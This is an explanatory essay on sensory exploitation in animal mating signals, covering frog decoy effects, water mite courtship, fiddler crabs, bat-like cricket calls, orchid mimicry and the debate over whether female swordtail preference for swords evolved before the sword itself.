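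The ceiling experiment is the better evidence that the preference reversed, because females significantly preferred B without the decoy and A with it. In the floor experiment, the initial preference for B over A was not statistically significant, according to *Decoy calls unexpectedly change a frog’s mate preference* (2015), a biologist's post about the study on the blog Why Evolution Is True. The decoy there turned a weak preference for B, or no preference, into a clear preference for A.

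Lea and Ryan called these choices irrational in the economist's sense, meaning inconsistent but not necessarily bad. Females have to choose quickly among many callers while predators are nearby. In UT Austin's *Froggy Went a Courtin'*, Lea suggested that a simple rule such as "avoid the extreme option" might do better than choosing at random. The biologist on Why Evolution Is True doubted the paper's adaptive explanations. He argued that haste or confusion could explain why a female stops preferring B, but not why she starts preferring A.

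The economist Natenzon offered an explanation that does predict the switch. A frog that listens briefly has only imperfect evidence about each male, and some pairs are easier to compare than others. Females chose the worse call 31% of the time between B and C, the best and worst calls, but only 16% of the time between A and C. If difficulty depended on value alone, they should have made the fewest mistakes between B and C. Natenzon attributes the result to similarity, because A and C are more alike acoustically than B and C are. For a given difference in value, it is easier to judge which of two options is better when they are more similar.

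Imagine a frog that can tell only that A is better than C. Before she listens, any of the six possible rankings of three males is equally likely. Knowing that A beats C leaves three:

- B, A, C
- A, B, C
- A, C, B

A is the best male in two of these three rankings, so a female with no other information should choose A. In practice she also has some evidence about B, which is why some females still choose him. When only A and B call, she has no such reason to favour A, and even weak evidence for B can lead her to choose him. The argument holds equally if she cannot reach C, because C is useful to her only as a comparison.

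Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, developed the argument into a general model and used the frog data to show how it can outperform standard models in which preferences vary at random. This is good evidence that the frogs' choices could come from a sensible use of limited information, but it does not show that frogs make anything like this calculation. A much simpler rule could have the same effect. Giving females longer to listen might help separate these explanations. If Natenzon's account is right, females with enough time to judge all three calls should go back to choosing B, but they would have no reason to if they were following a fixed rule against extreme options.

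No one has shown that females who switch to A have fewer or weaker offspring. B is the "better" call only because females choose it more often in paired tests. Whether or not the females' rule is sensible, a male might exploit it by calling beside a rival who is similar to him but slightly worse, attracting more females without changing his own call. Lea planned to test whether males do this.

### Hiding as part of a display

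Many courting males don't display as intensely as they can for as long as they can, as we would expect if females simply preferred the strongest signal. Male tragopans, a kind of pheasant, crouch behind an object and then suddenly reveal brightly coloured flaps of skin. Male Vogelkop bowerbirds call from inside a hut they build, out of the female's sight. MacGillavry and colleagues propose two ways such displays might fit biases in the receiver, but the evidence for both hypotheses is mostly indirect.

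One proposal is that females respond to contrast over time. Animals gradually stop responding to a repeated stimulus (habituation), and a change can restore their attention. Female grackles were more attracted to artificial songs with several kinds of syllable than to repetitions of one syllable, although male grackles don't have complex song repertoires. Akre and Ryan found that female túngara frogs remembered complex calls better than simple ones. These experiments varied the complexity of sounds, so they don't show that pauses or changes in intensity make a visual display more attractive.

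The other proposal is a "curiosity bias". Animals seek information even when they can't use it. In one experiment, macaques usually chose to learn in advance whether food was coming, although this did not affect their chance of getting it. Pigeons and starlings will even give up part of a reward for such information. A male who hides may draw a female closer because she wants to resolve her uncertainty, and resolving it may be rewarding in itself.

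The hypothesis is weakest in explaining how curiosity leads to mating, since a female might inspect a hidden male and then leave. MacGillavry and colleagues suggest that she may attribute the pleasure of finding out to the male himself, or remember him better, but they acknowledge that the first idea is speculative. They predict that hiding displays should be more common in species whose females visit several males repeatedly before choosing, because memory matters more there. Delay also takes up the female's time and may expose her to predators, so the bias should be more useful to males of long-lived species that can tolerate slow courtship.

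Hiding may instead make the male less frightening. In some species males force copulation, and a vigorous display can look like an attack. When spotted bowerbirds court, an avenue of sticks stands between the male and female. When researchers destroyed one wall of the avenue, females oriented themselves more towards the remaining wall, as expected if it made them feel safer. But male visitors also seem to startle at these displays, which suggests a general reflex rather than a specific fear of coercion. A male could benefit from several of these effects at once. To separate them, researchers would need to vary contrast, uncertainty and threat independently. No one has yet tested the curiosity bias in courtship.

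### Efficacy and exploitation

An effective signal counts as sensory exploitation only if the receiver's bias existed before the signal. A display that uses both sight and sound would qualify if animals already learned better from the two together, but not if receivers evolved to notice the display because it carried useful information. Weber's law almost certainly predates most signals, but it describes how strongly receivers respond to a difference, not which stimuli they favour. It therefore limits how far a signal can usefully grow more than it creates a preference for signals to exploit.

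Exploitation in this sense can also be good communication, because a signal that suits a female's senses can save her time and reduce her risk. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, argued that when full assessment is slow or risky and the extra information is of little use, receivers do better to settle for signals that are easier to assess.

Memory can also leave receivers open to deception. A memorable pattern protects a poisonous insect from attack and a bird from a bad meal. A harmless insect that evolves the same pattern is protected by the same memory, but the bird loses food it could have eaten.

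## Water mites and other signals that imitate food, shelter or mates

A sensory trap works much like a harmless insect's warning pattern, which exploits a response that birds learned from a different animal. The stimulus a trap imitates may be food, a hiding place, a predator or a mate. The water mite *Neumania papillator* is a standard example. Heather Proctor, then at the University of Toronto, studied how the mite's courtship works and when the parts of that courtship evolved.

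### A courtship that begins like a hunt

*N. papillator* is about half a millimetre long. Both sexes perch on water plants and ambush passing copepods, the small crustaceans they eat. A mite stands on its four hind legs and holds its four front legs out in the water, a posture called net-stance. When a copepod makes the water vibrate, the mite turns towards the vibration and clutches at its source.

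Proctor (1991) described the mite's courtship in *Courtship in the water mite Neumania papillator*. It usually goes like this:

1. A male swims or walks around until he finds a female.
2. He circles her slowly and trembles his first and second legs near her.
3. If she is in net-stance, she turns towards him and often clutches him. This does not injure him, and he carries on courting.
4. He sticks between six and eighteen spermatophores, or packets of sperm, to the surface in front of her. For about a minute he fans his fourth pair of legs over them, which drives water across the packets towards her.
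5. If she is receptive, she rubs her underside over the packets and later moves the sperm into her genital opening.

Until the fourth step, the female treats the male much as she would a copepod. Proctor saw females stop hunting and start courting only after the current reached them, and concluded that it carried a pheromone from the packets. Rival males also behave as if the current matters. They tolerate each other while trembling, but once one male has deposited packets, another will often trample them and interfere with his fanning.

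The pheromone in *N. papillator* is still an inference. Więcek, Knapp and Greczka (2025), in *Behavioral evidence suggests the presence of a female-emitted sex pheromone*, cite the species as an example of how most evidence for sex pheromones in water mites comes from observations not verified by experiment. They tested another species, *Arrenurus globator*, whose males also fan their legs. They kept 130 mites of one sex in a small container of water for about three days, then released some of that water on one side of a dish and plain water on the other. Of 30 males, 24 responded to the water from females and none to the plain water. None of 30 females responded to the water from males.

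Więcek and colleagues therefore think males of that species probably fan their legs to pick up a female's scent rather than to spread their own. This explanation fits *N. papillator* less well, because the male has already found the female and fans over the packets he has just laid. The females in the experiment may also have ignored the males' water because they had already mated, which the researchers could not control.

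The sensory trap can explain only why a female turns and clutches the male. Więcek (2015) notes in *Effects of the evolution of intromission on courtship complexity* that in water mites that pair without copulating, the female controls whether she takes up the sperm. A female *N. papillator* that has clutched a male can still ignore his sperm packets.

### Why Proctor thought females were hunting

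In 1991, Proctor found that male water mites trembled their legs at frequencies within the range that copepods produce. Females rarely turned or clutched unless males or copepods were present. Females that Proctor had left unfed turned towards males and clutched them significantly more often than well-fed females did.

The hunger result is the most informative of the three because the main rival explanations don't predict it. If females responded to trembling because it indicated a healthy male, or a male of the right species, there would be no obvious reason for a recent meal to weaken their response. A meal should weaken it if they respond because trembling feels like a copepod. Hunger might make a mite more responsive to everything, but that would not explain why trembling falls within the range of vibrations that copepods produce.

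When a female turns and clutches a male, he can tell that she is there and that he is in front of her. Water mites' eyes cannot form images, so he cannot see which way she is facing, and sperm packets he deposits behind her may go to waste. Males sometimes trembled at perches that females had recently left, perhaps because some scent remained, but Proctor never saw them deposit packets there. Trembling may therefore save a male from wasting sperm on an empty perch.

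Males did not seem to use the response to choose among females. Proctor found no evidence that they favored hungry females or virgins when depositing packets, although virgins stayed longer with courting males.

A male can benefit from imitating prey only if the female's attack does not harm him. A male spider that enters a female's web also sends vibrations through the threads she uses to detect prey, but she may eat him. *A meal or a male* reports that the faint vibrations of courting male black widows do not trigger a predatory response in females. When females detect prey and mates in the same way, selection can therefore favour either male signals that resemble prey or ones that do not.

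### Dating the posture and the trembling

The experiments show how females respond now, but not whether the hunting response existed before males began to tremble, which sensory exploitation requires. To investigate the order, Proctor built an evolutionary tree in *Sensory exploitation and the evolution of male mating behaviour* (1992), using 28 features of the bodies and behaviour of *N. papillator*, nine other species in its family and three species from outside it. She then worked out where on the tree net-stance and trembling were likely to have appeared, preferring histories that needed the fewest evolutionary changes.

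Two evolutionary histories were equally well supported. In both, net-stance evolved once, in a common ancestor of *Neumania* and a related genus, *Unionicola*. In one, trembling evolved in that same ancestor, and in the other, it evolved later, twice.

The two histories can require the same number of changes because losing a behaviour also counts as a change. If trembling occurs in two branches of the group but not in a third, it could have been gained twice, or gained once early on and then lost once. Both explanations need two changes, so we cannot choose between them by counting changes.

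Only the history with two later origins of trembling shows that the hunting posture came first. In that history, male trembling evolved separately in two lineages whose females already hunted in net-stance. If both behaviours appeared on the same branch, the tree cannot show which came first. Net-stance might have been much older than trembling or slightly younger, because a single branch can represent a very long time and the comparison does not reveal the order of events within it.

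Proctor nevertheless considered the combined evidence from the two studies strong, and there are good reasons to agree. Neither history places trembling on an earlier branch than net-stance, an order that would have counted against the hypothesis. Both sexes also use net-stance to catch food, so it would have been useful before any male trembled. If trembling works by making females hunt, it would have been useless until there was a hunting response to trigger. Net-stance therefore more likely came first, even if both evolved in the same ancestor.

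Net-stance is only the visible part of the hunting response, so mites could have sensed prey by vibration before they evolved the habit of holding out their front legs. The bias would then be older than the posture, and males could have exploited it from the start. But trembling might have begun with a different function and come to resemble prey later, and a comparison of thirteen species can't rule that out.

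Data from more species would help, but biologists have watched few water mites mate. Proctor wrote in 1997 that mating observations existed for only 24 of more than 340 genera, nearly all from North America and Europe. Experiments could also help. If females of a species whose males don't tremble clutched at a vibrating model, it would show that the hunting response is enough by itself, although males of an ancestral species may have trembled.

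### Mud pillars and sand hoods

Fiddler crabs live on open flats where birds hunt them. A female ready to mate leaves her burrow and visits several males before choosing one, exposed as she walks between them. In some species the male builds a structure beside his burrow entrance, such as a mud pillar or a sand hood. John Christy and his colleagues proposed that these structures exploit the crabs' habit of running to upright objects when they need cover.

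Several of their findings support this. Females approach the structures whether or not they are looking for a mate, and species whose males do not build them are also attracted to them. The second finding comes from the kind of comparison that Basolo's criteria require. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* also reports that pillars and hoods become more attractive to females when the risk of predation seems higher.

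*Is female preference for large sexual ornaments due to a bias* examined whether the same habit could explain a preference for larger structures, using semidomes, another structure that courting males build. Females searching for mates preferred males with full-sized semidomes to males with half-sized ones, and half-sized ones to none. Females that were not courting also moved towards larger semidomes when threatened by a predator, whatever their reproductive stage. This match suggests that the escape response favours both building a structure and making it bigger, at least within the natural range of sizes.

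The crab's claw may exploit a different response to predators from the one that may guide the female to the male's burrow. On a flat beach, most things that rise above a crab's visual horizon are potential threats, and its visual system treats them as such. A courting male waves his huge claw above that line, which draws the female's attention as a moving predator would.

If these signals mainly help a female find a burrow quickly, small differences between them may matter little to her. *Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* tested this by filming 28 visits by females on a beach in Panama where birds called grackles often eat the crabs. It compared each chosen male with his nearest courting neighbour. The two did not differ in claw length or in the height and shape of their waves. While the female approached, the chosen male waved less than his neighbour, and when their waves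 overlapped, he was less likely to have started first. In some fiddler crabs elsewhere, females prefer males that wave faster or start first.

The researchers argued that their sample was large enough because it revealed these two differences, but it could still have been too small to reveal others. It was certainly too small for a reliable comparison of sand hoods, which 6 of 29 chosen males and 2 of 29 neighbours had. The study supports the idea that waving works as a beacon, but it doesn't rule out that females also learn something about the male from it.

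A female water mite that clutches a trembling male as if he were a copepod gets no prey. A crab that runs to a sand hood does find shelter, because the hood stands beside a burrow.

### Crickets that call like bats

Male crickets in a group called the Lebinthini make high-pitched calls like those of bats, and find females by the vibrations they make when they shake in reply. In most other crickets, males sing at less than half that pitch, and females walk towards them. Those crickets avoid high-pitched sounds, which can make them jerk, a reflex called the acoustic startle response. After a lebinthine male calls and the female shakes, he moves a few centimetres towards the vibration before calling again.

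Kingwell's *Cricket males' aggressive take on 'Marco Polo' sets the stage* describes experiments in which Hannah ter Hofstede investigated whether the female's reply came from the startle response. She played high and low sounds to two lebinthine species and four related species of field cricket. None of them startled at the low sounds. All four field cricket species twitched at the high sounds, shaking the surface they stood on, and the calls of lebinthine males were high enough to cause this twitch. The lebinthines did not startle at any pitch she tried, and their females shook only in reply to male calls.

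Field crickets provide the evidence that the female response evolved before the high-pitched male call. Their males still call at a low pitch, as the ancestors of the lebinthines probably did, yet their females already flinch at high-pitched sounds, a movement that could reveal where they are. Field crickets avoid high calls, so this earlier response was not an attraction to them.

Lebinthine hearing has changed since then. Ordinary field crickets have one nerve cell that responds to the low song of males and another for the high calls of bats. Ter Hofstede, Schöneich and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of a Communication System by Sensory Exploitation of Startle Behavior*, proposed that lebinthine communication began with a startle response. They recorded from the corresponding cells in lebinthines and found them tuned only to high sounds. The cell for low song may have disappeared or become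 tuned to higher sounds. Schneider, Römer and colleagues (2017), in *Hearing with exceptionally thin tympana*, found that the front eardrums in nine species of the wider subfamily were extremely thin, down to 0.35 micrometres. The eardrum of one lebinthine they measured was highly sensitive to high frequencies.

The evidence that crickets responded to high-pitched sound before lebinthine males began calling at a high pitch comes from related crickets that never evolved this calling system. Lebinthine females have ears suited to the males' calls, so a researcher who studied only lebinthines could reasonably conclude that signal and hearing had evolved together. Much of that fit probably did evolve after the first high calls.

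The date of the system's origin provides another check. A startle response that evolved because of bats cannot be older than bats that hunt by sound. According to the title of a later study, a "novel system of communication in crickets originated at the same time as bat echolocation." This is compatible with exploitation, but it leaves less time for the response to have evolved first than a later origin of the system would. As in Proctor's tree, the order of two changes is unclear when they appear together.

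### Orange guppies and other uncertain models

To show that a signal is a sensory trap, researchers need to know what it resembles, and sometimes more than one answer is plausible. Male nursery web spiders court females with prey wrapped in white silk. Biologists have argued that a female might take the parcel because it resembles her egg sac and triggers a response that evolved for looking after eggs, but also that she might take it for the food inside. Comparing hungry and well-fed females, as Proctor did with water mites, would be one way to separate these explanations, because hunger should affect a female's interest in food more than her care of eggs.

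The guppy is a better-known example of the same difficulty. Male guppies have orange patches, and females in many populations prefer males with more orange. Guppies also eat orange fruit that falls into their streams. Helen Rodd and three colleagues proposed that the preference began as a response to food. They found that guppies of both sexes were more attracted to orange objects than to those of other colours, even outside courtship. Females tended to prefer orange males more strongly in populations where the fish were more attracted to orange objects.

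Males' attraction to orange objects is useful evidence because males do not choose mates for their orange patches. The comparison between populations is harder to interpret because the same correlation would appear if the causes were reversed. If females first evolved a preference for orange males, and the same eyes and brain respond to objects, the attraction to orange objects could be a by-product of mate choice.

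*Choosing a mate in a high predation environment* cites the guppy as an example of a signal that mimics food, but also refers readers to a paper by Rebecca Fuller and two colleagues that questions this explanation. Fuller's later simulations, which showed only weak carry-over from food to mates, are a further reason for caution. Light might also matter, as *A meal or a male* describes guppies as a case in which the light environment shaped the visual system, which in turn constrained the males' colours. If so, populations in different light could differ in their responses to both orange objects and orange males, even if fruit caused neither difference.

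Fruit therefore remains a plausible model stimulus for guppies, though the evidence is weaker than it is for copepods in the mites. Proctor changed how hungry female mites were and found that their response to males changed too. The corresponding test in guppies would be to alter their experience of orange food, or select on their response to it over several generations, and see whether females' choice of mates also changed.

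### Flowers that imitate female insects

Some orchids attract male insects by resembling females. In 1916, Maurice-Alexandre Pouyanne, a French lawyer and amateur botanist, and the Swiss botanist Henry Correvon described one such species, the mirror orchid, in Algeria. If someone sat on a sunny slope holding a small bunch of the orchids, male wasps flying nearby soon found the flowers, apparently by smell. A male would land with its head close to the flower's reproductive parts, push the tip of its abdomen into the long reddish hairs at the edge of the flower's lip, and move as if trying to mate.

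The male gets no nectar, but the flower sticks a packet of pollen to him, which he carries to the next orchid he tries to mate with. Scent and touch are often more important to the insect than the visual resemblance that humans notice most easily. The scent includes compounds that match those in the female's sex pheromone, and males can follow it from a long way off.

Many species in the mirror orchid's genus, *Ophrys*, produce alkanes and alkenes, simple waxy or oily compounds that probably had other functions before they attracted pollinators. In some lineages, plants that produced more of the compounds used by a local insect would have received more visits from its males. The proportions of these compounds still vary between populations of the same orchid and affect which insects come.

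Orchids that deceive their pollinators usually get fewer visits than flowers with nectar. But if an orchid imitates the scent of a female insect, a male that keeps responding to that scent will keep visiting the same kind of orchid, so he is less likely to leave its pollen on a different species. In one Australian orchid that imitates females, a larger share of the pollen reached other flowers of the same species than in orchids that appear to offer food but have none.

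The order of events is much easier to establish here than in the mites. Male insects follow the scent of females to find mates and would need to do so even if orchids did not exist, so the flowers cannot be the original reason for this response. The response may have changed since orchids began imitating the scent, particularly if males that avoid the flowers leave more young.

Most rival explanations of mating preferences cannot apply to orchids. A male wasp gets no food or help from the flower. The two cannot produce young, so he cannot gain good genes for his offspring, and Fisher's runaway process cannot start. The scent can spread among orchids simply because male wasps respond to it. A male water mite's trembling could have spread in the same way, but he can have young with the female, so explanations based on shared offspring remain possible.

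## Swordtail fish and the question of whether the preference came first

A male green swordtail has a sword, a long coloured extension of the lower edge of his tail fin, which grows only as he matures. The species belongs to *Xiphophorus*, a genus of small freshwater fish that live between northern Mexico and Honduras and consist of swordtails, most of which have swords, and platyfish, which don't. A long sword slows a male down when he flees and makes him easier for predators to see, so biologists usually explain the sword by female choice. Female green swordtails do prefer males with longer swords.

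Researchers can test whether the preference for swords came first by attaching artificial swords to males of related species that lack them. Biologists have not yet run a comparable test on water mites.

### Platyfish with artificial swords

Basolo's 1990 experiment used pairs of male southern platyfish. She surgically attached an extension to each male's tail. One male in each pair got an artificial sword, yellow with a black stripe along each edge, and the other got a transparent extension of the same length. Both males had therefore been through surgery and had to swim with an extension, but only one appeared to have a sword.

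All six females preferred the male with the visible sword. If females had no preference, the chance that all six would favour the same kind of male is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The sample was so small that the result would not have been statistically significant if even one female had chosen differently. But Basolo later got the same six-out-of-six result with a second species, the variable platyfish, and two other researchers confirmed that species' preference in 1994.

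The males in these tests were of the females' own species, so the females were not responding to some other difference between platyfish and swordtails. But the artificial sword made a male look longer, more colourful and more unusual, and the tests could not separate these effects.

The experiments are good evidence that the preference came first only if platyfish never had swords. If their ancestors had swords and lost them, the females' preference might have evolved with the sword and then outlasted it. Basolo calls this a residual preference and points to a 1987 study by Michael Ryan and William Wagner, which found that females in some species preferred male traits that their own species had apparently lost.

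### Did the ancestors of platyfish have swords?

Biologists approach this question by ancestral state reconstruction, inferring an ancestor's traits from its living descendants and their family tree. They also need an outgroup, a relative whose lineage split off before the group they are studying began to diversify. For *Xiphophorus* the usual outgroup is *Priapella*, a genus whose males have no swords.

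In 1990 most biologists thought that platyfish had split off before the swordtails diversified. Here is a simplified version of that tree, with the earliest split on the left:

```
──┬── Priapella (no sword)
  └──┬── platyfish (no sword)
     └──┬── northern swordtails (sword)
        └── southern swordtails (sword)
```

The simplest method of reconstruction is parsimony, which favors the history with the fewest changes. Proctor used it for water mites. On this tree, one change is enough if the sword appeared in the common ancestor of the northern and southern swordtails, after the platyfish had split off. If the common ancestor of platyfish and swordtails already had a sword, two changes are needed, because the sword must have appeared once and then disappeared in platyfish. Parsimony therefore suggests that platyfish never had swords.

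Now suppose that platyfish are the closest relatives of the northern swordtails:

```
──┬── Priapella (no sword)
  └──┬── southern swordtails (sword)
     └──┬── northern swordtails (sword)
        └── platyfish (no sword)
```

Reordering the splits among the same fish leaves two histories tied at two evolutionary changes each. In one, the sword appeared in the ancestor of all *Xiphophorus* and platyfish lost it. In the other, the ancestor had no sword, and northern and southern swordtails gained one separately.

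Without the outgroup *Priapella*, we could suppose that the sword was there from the beginning, and the first history would need only one change, the loss in platyfish. Because *Priapella* has no sword, the first history needs a second change, the sword's origin, which produces the tie.

Parsimony gives equal weight to gaining a sword and losing one, although a complicated ornament may be much easier to lose than to evolve. A second method, maximum likelihood, estimates how probable gains and losses are and identifies the ancestral state that makes the living species' traits most probable. Let g be the chance that a lineage gains a sword along one branch of the tree, and l the chance that it loses one. If all branches are equally long and changes are rare, the probability of a history with one gain and one loss is roughly g × l, and that of a history with two gains is roughly g × g. The first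 is l/g times as probable as the second. If losses are three times as likely as gains, an ancestor with a sword is therefore about three times as likely as one without. Real analyses also account for branch lengths, because a change is more likely on a longer branch.

### The molecular trees

In 1994 Axel Meyer and two colleagues published an evolutionary tree, based on parts of three genes, that placed platyfish among the swordtails. They concluded that the ancestor of the whole genus had a sword, which some lineages later lost and others regained. The preference that Basolo found in platyfish could then be left over from that ancestor.

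Basolo objected that Meyer's group had counted as a sword the short, colourless protrusion that males of two platyfish species have in the same place. In her definition, a complete sword has a long extension, a black stripe along each edge, and yellow, orange or green between the stripes. When she traced these parts separately on the group's own tree, the long extension and the upper black stripe seemed to have evolved several times within the genus, after its common ancestor. The history of the lower stripe and the colour was unclear. On that reading, the ancestor may have had only the protrusion, and no one knew whether females would find that attractive.

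The southern platyfish, the species in Basolo's first experiment, does not normally have a protrusion, but some individuals grow one after hormone treatment. The variable platyfish does not respond this way. The southern platyfish may therefore have inherited part of what it takes to make a sword, though this does not mean its ancestors ever had a complete one.

She also pointed out that a tree of male traits cannot show when females began to prefer those traits. Even if the ancestor of *Xiphophorus* had a complete sword, the preference could have evolved before the sword or together with it. The new tree therefore weakened the platyfish evidence without supporting any rival explanation of the preference.

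Other researchers got different answers depending on their definition and method. Wiens and Morris argued in 1996 that a colourless protrusion should not count as a sword, because Basolo's females had shown a preference for coloured swords. With this definition and parsimony, they concluded that the ancestor had no sword. A later analysis using the same definition with maximum likelihood did not settle whether the ancestor had a sword.

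Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013), in *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, tried to settle the question with more species and more genes. They compared eleven stretches of DNA from the cell nucleus and two from the mitochondria, which fish inherit from their mothers, in all 26 known species. The nuclear DNA gave a tree like the second one above, with southern swordtails splitting off first. They then reconstructed the sword's history on that tree under several definitions, some counting any extension and others only a coloured one.

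Maximum likelihood favoured an ancestor with a sword under every definition tested, giving that state between 92.1% and 99.6% of the total likelihood. Parsimony never favoured an ancestor without a sword, but it left the answer undecided under some definitions, particularly those that required colour, as we would expect from the tie in the second tree.

These percentages assume that the tree and the model of change are right, so they overstate how certain we can be. The mitochondrial DNA gave a different tree, in which northern swordtails split off first and platyfish were closest to southern swordtails. The evidence for the deepest splits was fairly weak in both trees. This disagreement matters less for the history of the sword, because platyfish fall among the swordtails in both trees and both produce the same tie under parsimony.

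Interbreeding is a more basic difficulty, because a branching tree assumes that lineages stay separate after they split. Kang and colleagues found two sworded species whose nuclear DNA resembled that of southern swordtails but whose mitochondrial DNA resembled that of platyfish. Most likely, female platyfish mated with male swordtails and their descendants became new species. Du, Ricci and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogenomic analyses of all species of swordtail fishes*, concluded from genome data that hybridization in the genus preceded the formation of species. If genes for swords passed between lineages, a lineage could have gained a sword without evolving one independently, and counting gains and losses on a tree could be misleading.

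### How easily swords disappear

The case for a sworded ancestor is stronger if swords are easy to lose. Preising, Gunn and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Recurrent evolution of small body size and loss of the sword ornament* by sequencing whole genomes, using mostly wild-caught fish for the northern swordtails. They were particularly interested in *X. continens*, a northern swordtail whose males are small and have no swords. Two earlier genomic studies had placed it next to *X. pygmaeus*, another small species without swords, which suggested that the two might have inherited these traits from a common ancestor. At least one of those studies had used a laboratory strain.

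Data from the wild fish instead placed *X. continens* closest to *X. montezumae*, which has one of the most dramatic swords in the genus. *X. continens* must therefore have lost its sword since the two species separated. Preising and colleagues counted this as the third loss among the northern swordtails and the fourth in the genus. They found little sign that *X. continens* had acquired its small size and plain tail by interbreeding with *X. pygmaeus* or its relatives, although they could not rule it out.

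Across the genus, species with smaller males tended to have less developed swords, smaller back fins and fewer vertical bars. Males of *X. continens* and *X. pygmaeus* do not court females but force them to mate. Such males probably gain little from being attractive, so a sword may harm them more than it helps.

Preising and colleagues counted the losses by simple parsimony and did not formally reconstruct the ancestor of the genus. But if northern swordtails have lost the sword three times, platyfish could plausibly have lost it too. In the calculation above, l is probably larger than g, which favours a sworded ancestor.

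### Why *Priapella* matters more

In 1995 Basolo published tests of *Priapella olmecae*, a species in the outgroup. She again compared males with artificial swords to males with transparent extensions, and 13 of 14 females preferred the swords. If females had no preference, a result at least this one-sided would occur about 0.2% of the time.

In another experiment, Basolo paired each of 12 females with a single male of her own species that had an artificial sword, and varied the length of the swords. The females spent more time in courtship with males that had longer swords (r = 0.9). The preference seems to be open-ended, at least over the lengths she tested, so it would have favoured the first swords and then longer ones.

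These results avoid the problem with platyfish. *Priapella* split from *Xiphophorus* before the ancestor of all living *Xiphophorus*, so even if that ancestor had a sword, *Priapella* females did not inherit their preference from it. The simplest explanation is that the common ancestor of the two genera had the preference but no sword. If so, the preference came first, whichever *Xiphophorus* tree is right.

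There are two ways to avoid that conclusion. The two genera may have evolved the preference separately, though that would need two changes instead of one. Or their common ancestor may have had a sword that *Priapella* later lost, as platyfish may have lost theirs. Swords seem easy to lose, so this isn't absurd, but there is much less evidence for it than for a loss in platyfish. *Priapella* males have no part of a sword, not even the short protrusion, and *Xiphophorus* is the only genus in the family known to have a complete one.

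Ord (2026) writes in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, a review of how animal signals evolve, that later analyses have continued to support the view that the preference came first. That is a reasonable judgement of the evidence as a whole, but the evidence has changed since 1990. The platyfish experiments are still good evidence that females can prefer an ornament their own males lack, but they are now weak evidence about whether the preference evolved before the sword. The case for the preference coming first rests mainly on tests of a single species of *Priapella*.

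### What do females see in a sword?

Rosenthal and Evans concluded that female green swordtails prefer swords because of a bias for large apparent size. The results of these experiments can be explained without a preference for swords as such. A bias for size would make a sword useful to a mature male. Males stop growing, or nearly stop, when they mature, so a male who is small at that point will stay small, but a sword can make him look bigger.

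Ord calls the sword a "cheat" for this reason and compares it with the large back fins of male sailfin mollies, fish from the same family as swordtails. Female sailfin mollies also prefer large males, and the fin makes a male look bigger. In a video experiment that Ord describes, females of two molly species preferred males of their own species with digitally added swords. The same bias could have favoured a sword in mollies if the right mutations had occurred, but sailfin mollies evolved a large back fin instead.

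A bias for larger bodies explains the preference for swords less well in *Priapella* than in green swordtails. In *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, Basolo (1998) compared how females of both responded to swords and body size. Green swordtails preferred longer swords and larger bodies about equally strongly. *Priapella* females preferred males with swords but showed no preference for larger males, so Basolo concluded that an ancestral bias for body size could not by itself explain their preference for swords.

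This is a serious problem for the size explanation, because *Priapella* provides the best evidence that the preference came first. Ord treats the origin of the bias as largely settled, but most of the evidence he cites for a size preference comes from other fish. *Priapella* females may have a response to a male's length or outline that a larger body does not trigger. A sword makes a male longer without making him deeper, whereas a larger body is normally both longer and deeper. Experiments that varied length and depth separately could test this.

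Basolo found that the strength of the preference for swords differed between the two species, so it must also have changed in at least one of them since the two genera separated. Green swordtails' preference for large bodies may have evolved after the split. If so, studying green swordtails might show why females prefer swords today but not why they first did.

Basolo and Delaney (2001), in *Male biases for male characteristics in females*, tested whether males also preferred partners with swords. *Priapella* males did, but green swordtail males did not. Neither sex of *Priapella* has a sword, so the males could not have gained this preference by choosing among sworded females. When both sexes favour a trait that neither has, the preference is more likely to come from how the species perceives other fish in general than from females judging the quality of males.

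### Colour and the black margin

Female green swordtails respond to more than a male's overall size. Trainor and Basolo (2006), in *Location, location, location*, describe four components of the sword that female choice favours, namely its size and its three coloured stripes. If females responded only to overall size, a plain extension should attract them as much as a striped one of the same length, provided they could see both equally well.

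Caves and Kelley (2025), in *The perceptual effects of signal components*, investigated whether and how the black stripes might affect females' judgement of size. They animated a courting male in six sizes, each with and without the sword's black margins. They filled in the missing margins with the colour of the nearby fin, so the male stayed the same size. They showed 24 female green swordtails pairs of these animations on tablets at opposite ends of a tank. The two males in each pair differed in side-view area by between 16% and 66% of the larger male's area.

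When the males had black margins, females spent more time near the larger one, and their preference grew with the proportional difference in size, as Weber's law would suggest. Without the margins, the size difference barely predicted which male a female favoured. Females spent about as much time near the males with or without margins, so they had apparently not lost interest in males that lacked them.

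These results call for some caution. All the females saw the males with margins first, in an earlier experiment, and the males without margins five months later. They might have responded differently because they were older or had seen similar animations before. When Caves and Kelley analysed all the data together, the best model included an effect of the margin on preference for the larger male, but allowing the margin to change how strongly females responded to size differences did not improve the model.

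If the dark margin does help females compare sizes, it should benefit large males and harm small ones. The sword would then be less deceptive than Ord suggests, since its margin would help females see which males really were bigger, even if its length could make any male look bigger. The two effects could have evolved at different times, because the parts of the sword need not have appeared together.

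### Females that avoid swords

Not all females in this family favour swords. Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, tested *Heterandria bimaculata*, another species without swords, and found that females preferred males without them, regardless of sword length. The result makes it less likely that females in this family prefer anything unfamiliar. It also shows that an existing bias can work against a new ornament, so a male *Heterandria* born with a small sword might have had fewer matings than his rivals.

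This finding complicates the argument from *Priapella*, because *Heterandria* is also a close relative of *Xiphophorus*. According to Kang and colleagues, earlier trees of the family disagreed about which genus was closest to *Xiphophorus*, and their own unpublished tree placed both *Heterandria* and *Priapella* near it. If *Heterandria* split off before the other two genera separated, the preference could have evolved once, in the common ancestor of *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus*. But if *Heterandria* is closer to *Xiphophorus* than *Priapella* is, then either all three genera inherited the preference and *Heterandria* lost it, or *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus* evolved it separately.

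Evidence from mollies, which are more distant relatives, supports an old preference for swords that *Heterandria* later lost. If mollies, *Priapella* and *Xiphophorus* all inherited a bias that favours swords, it must be older than any of these genera. However, mollies may like digital swords only because they like large males, while *Priapella* females seem to have some other reason. In that case, the two preferences might have evolved separately.

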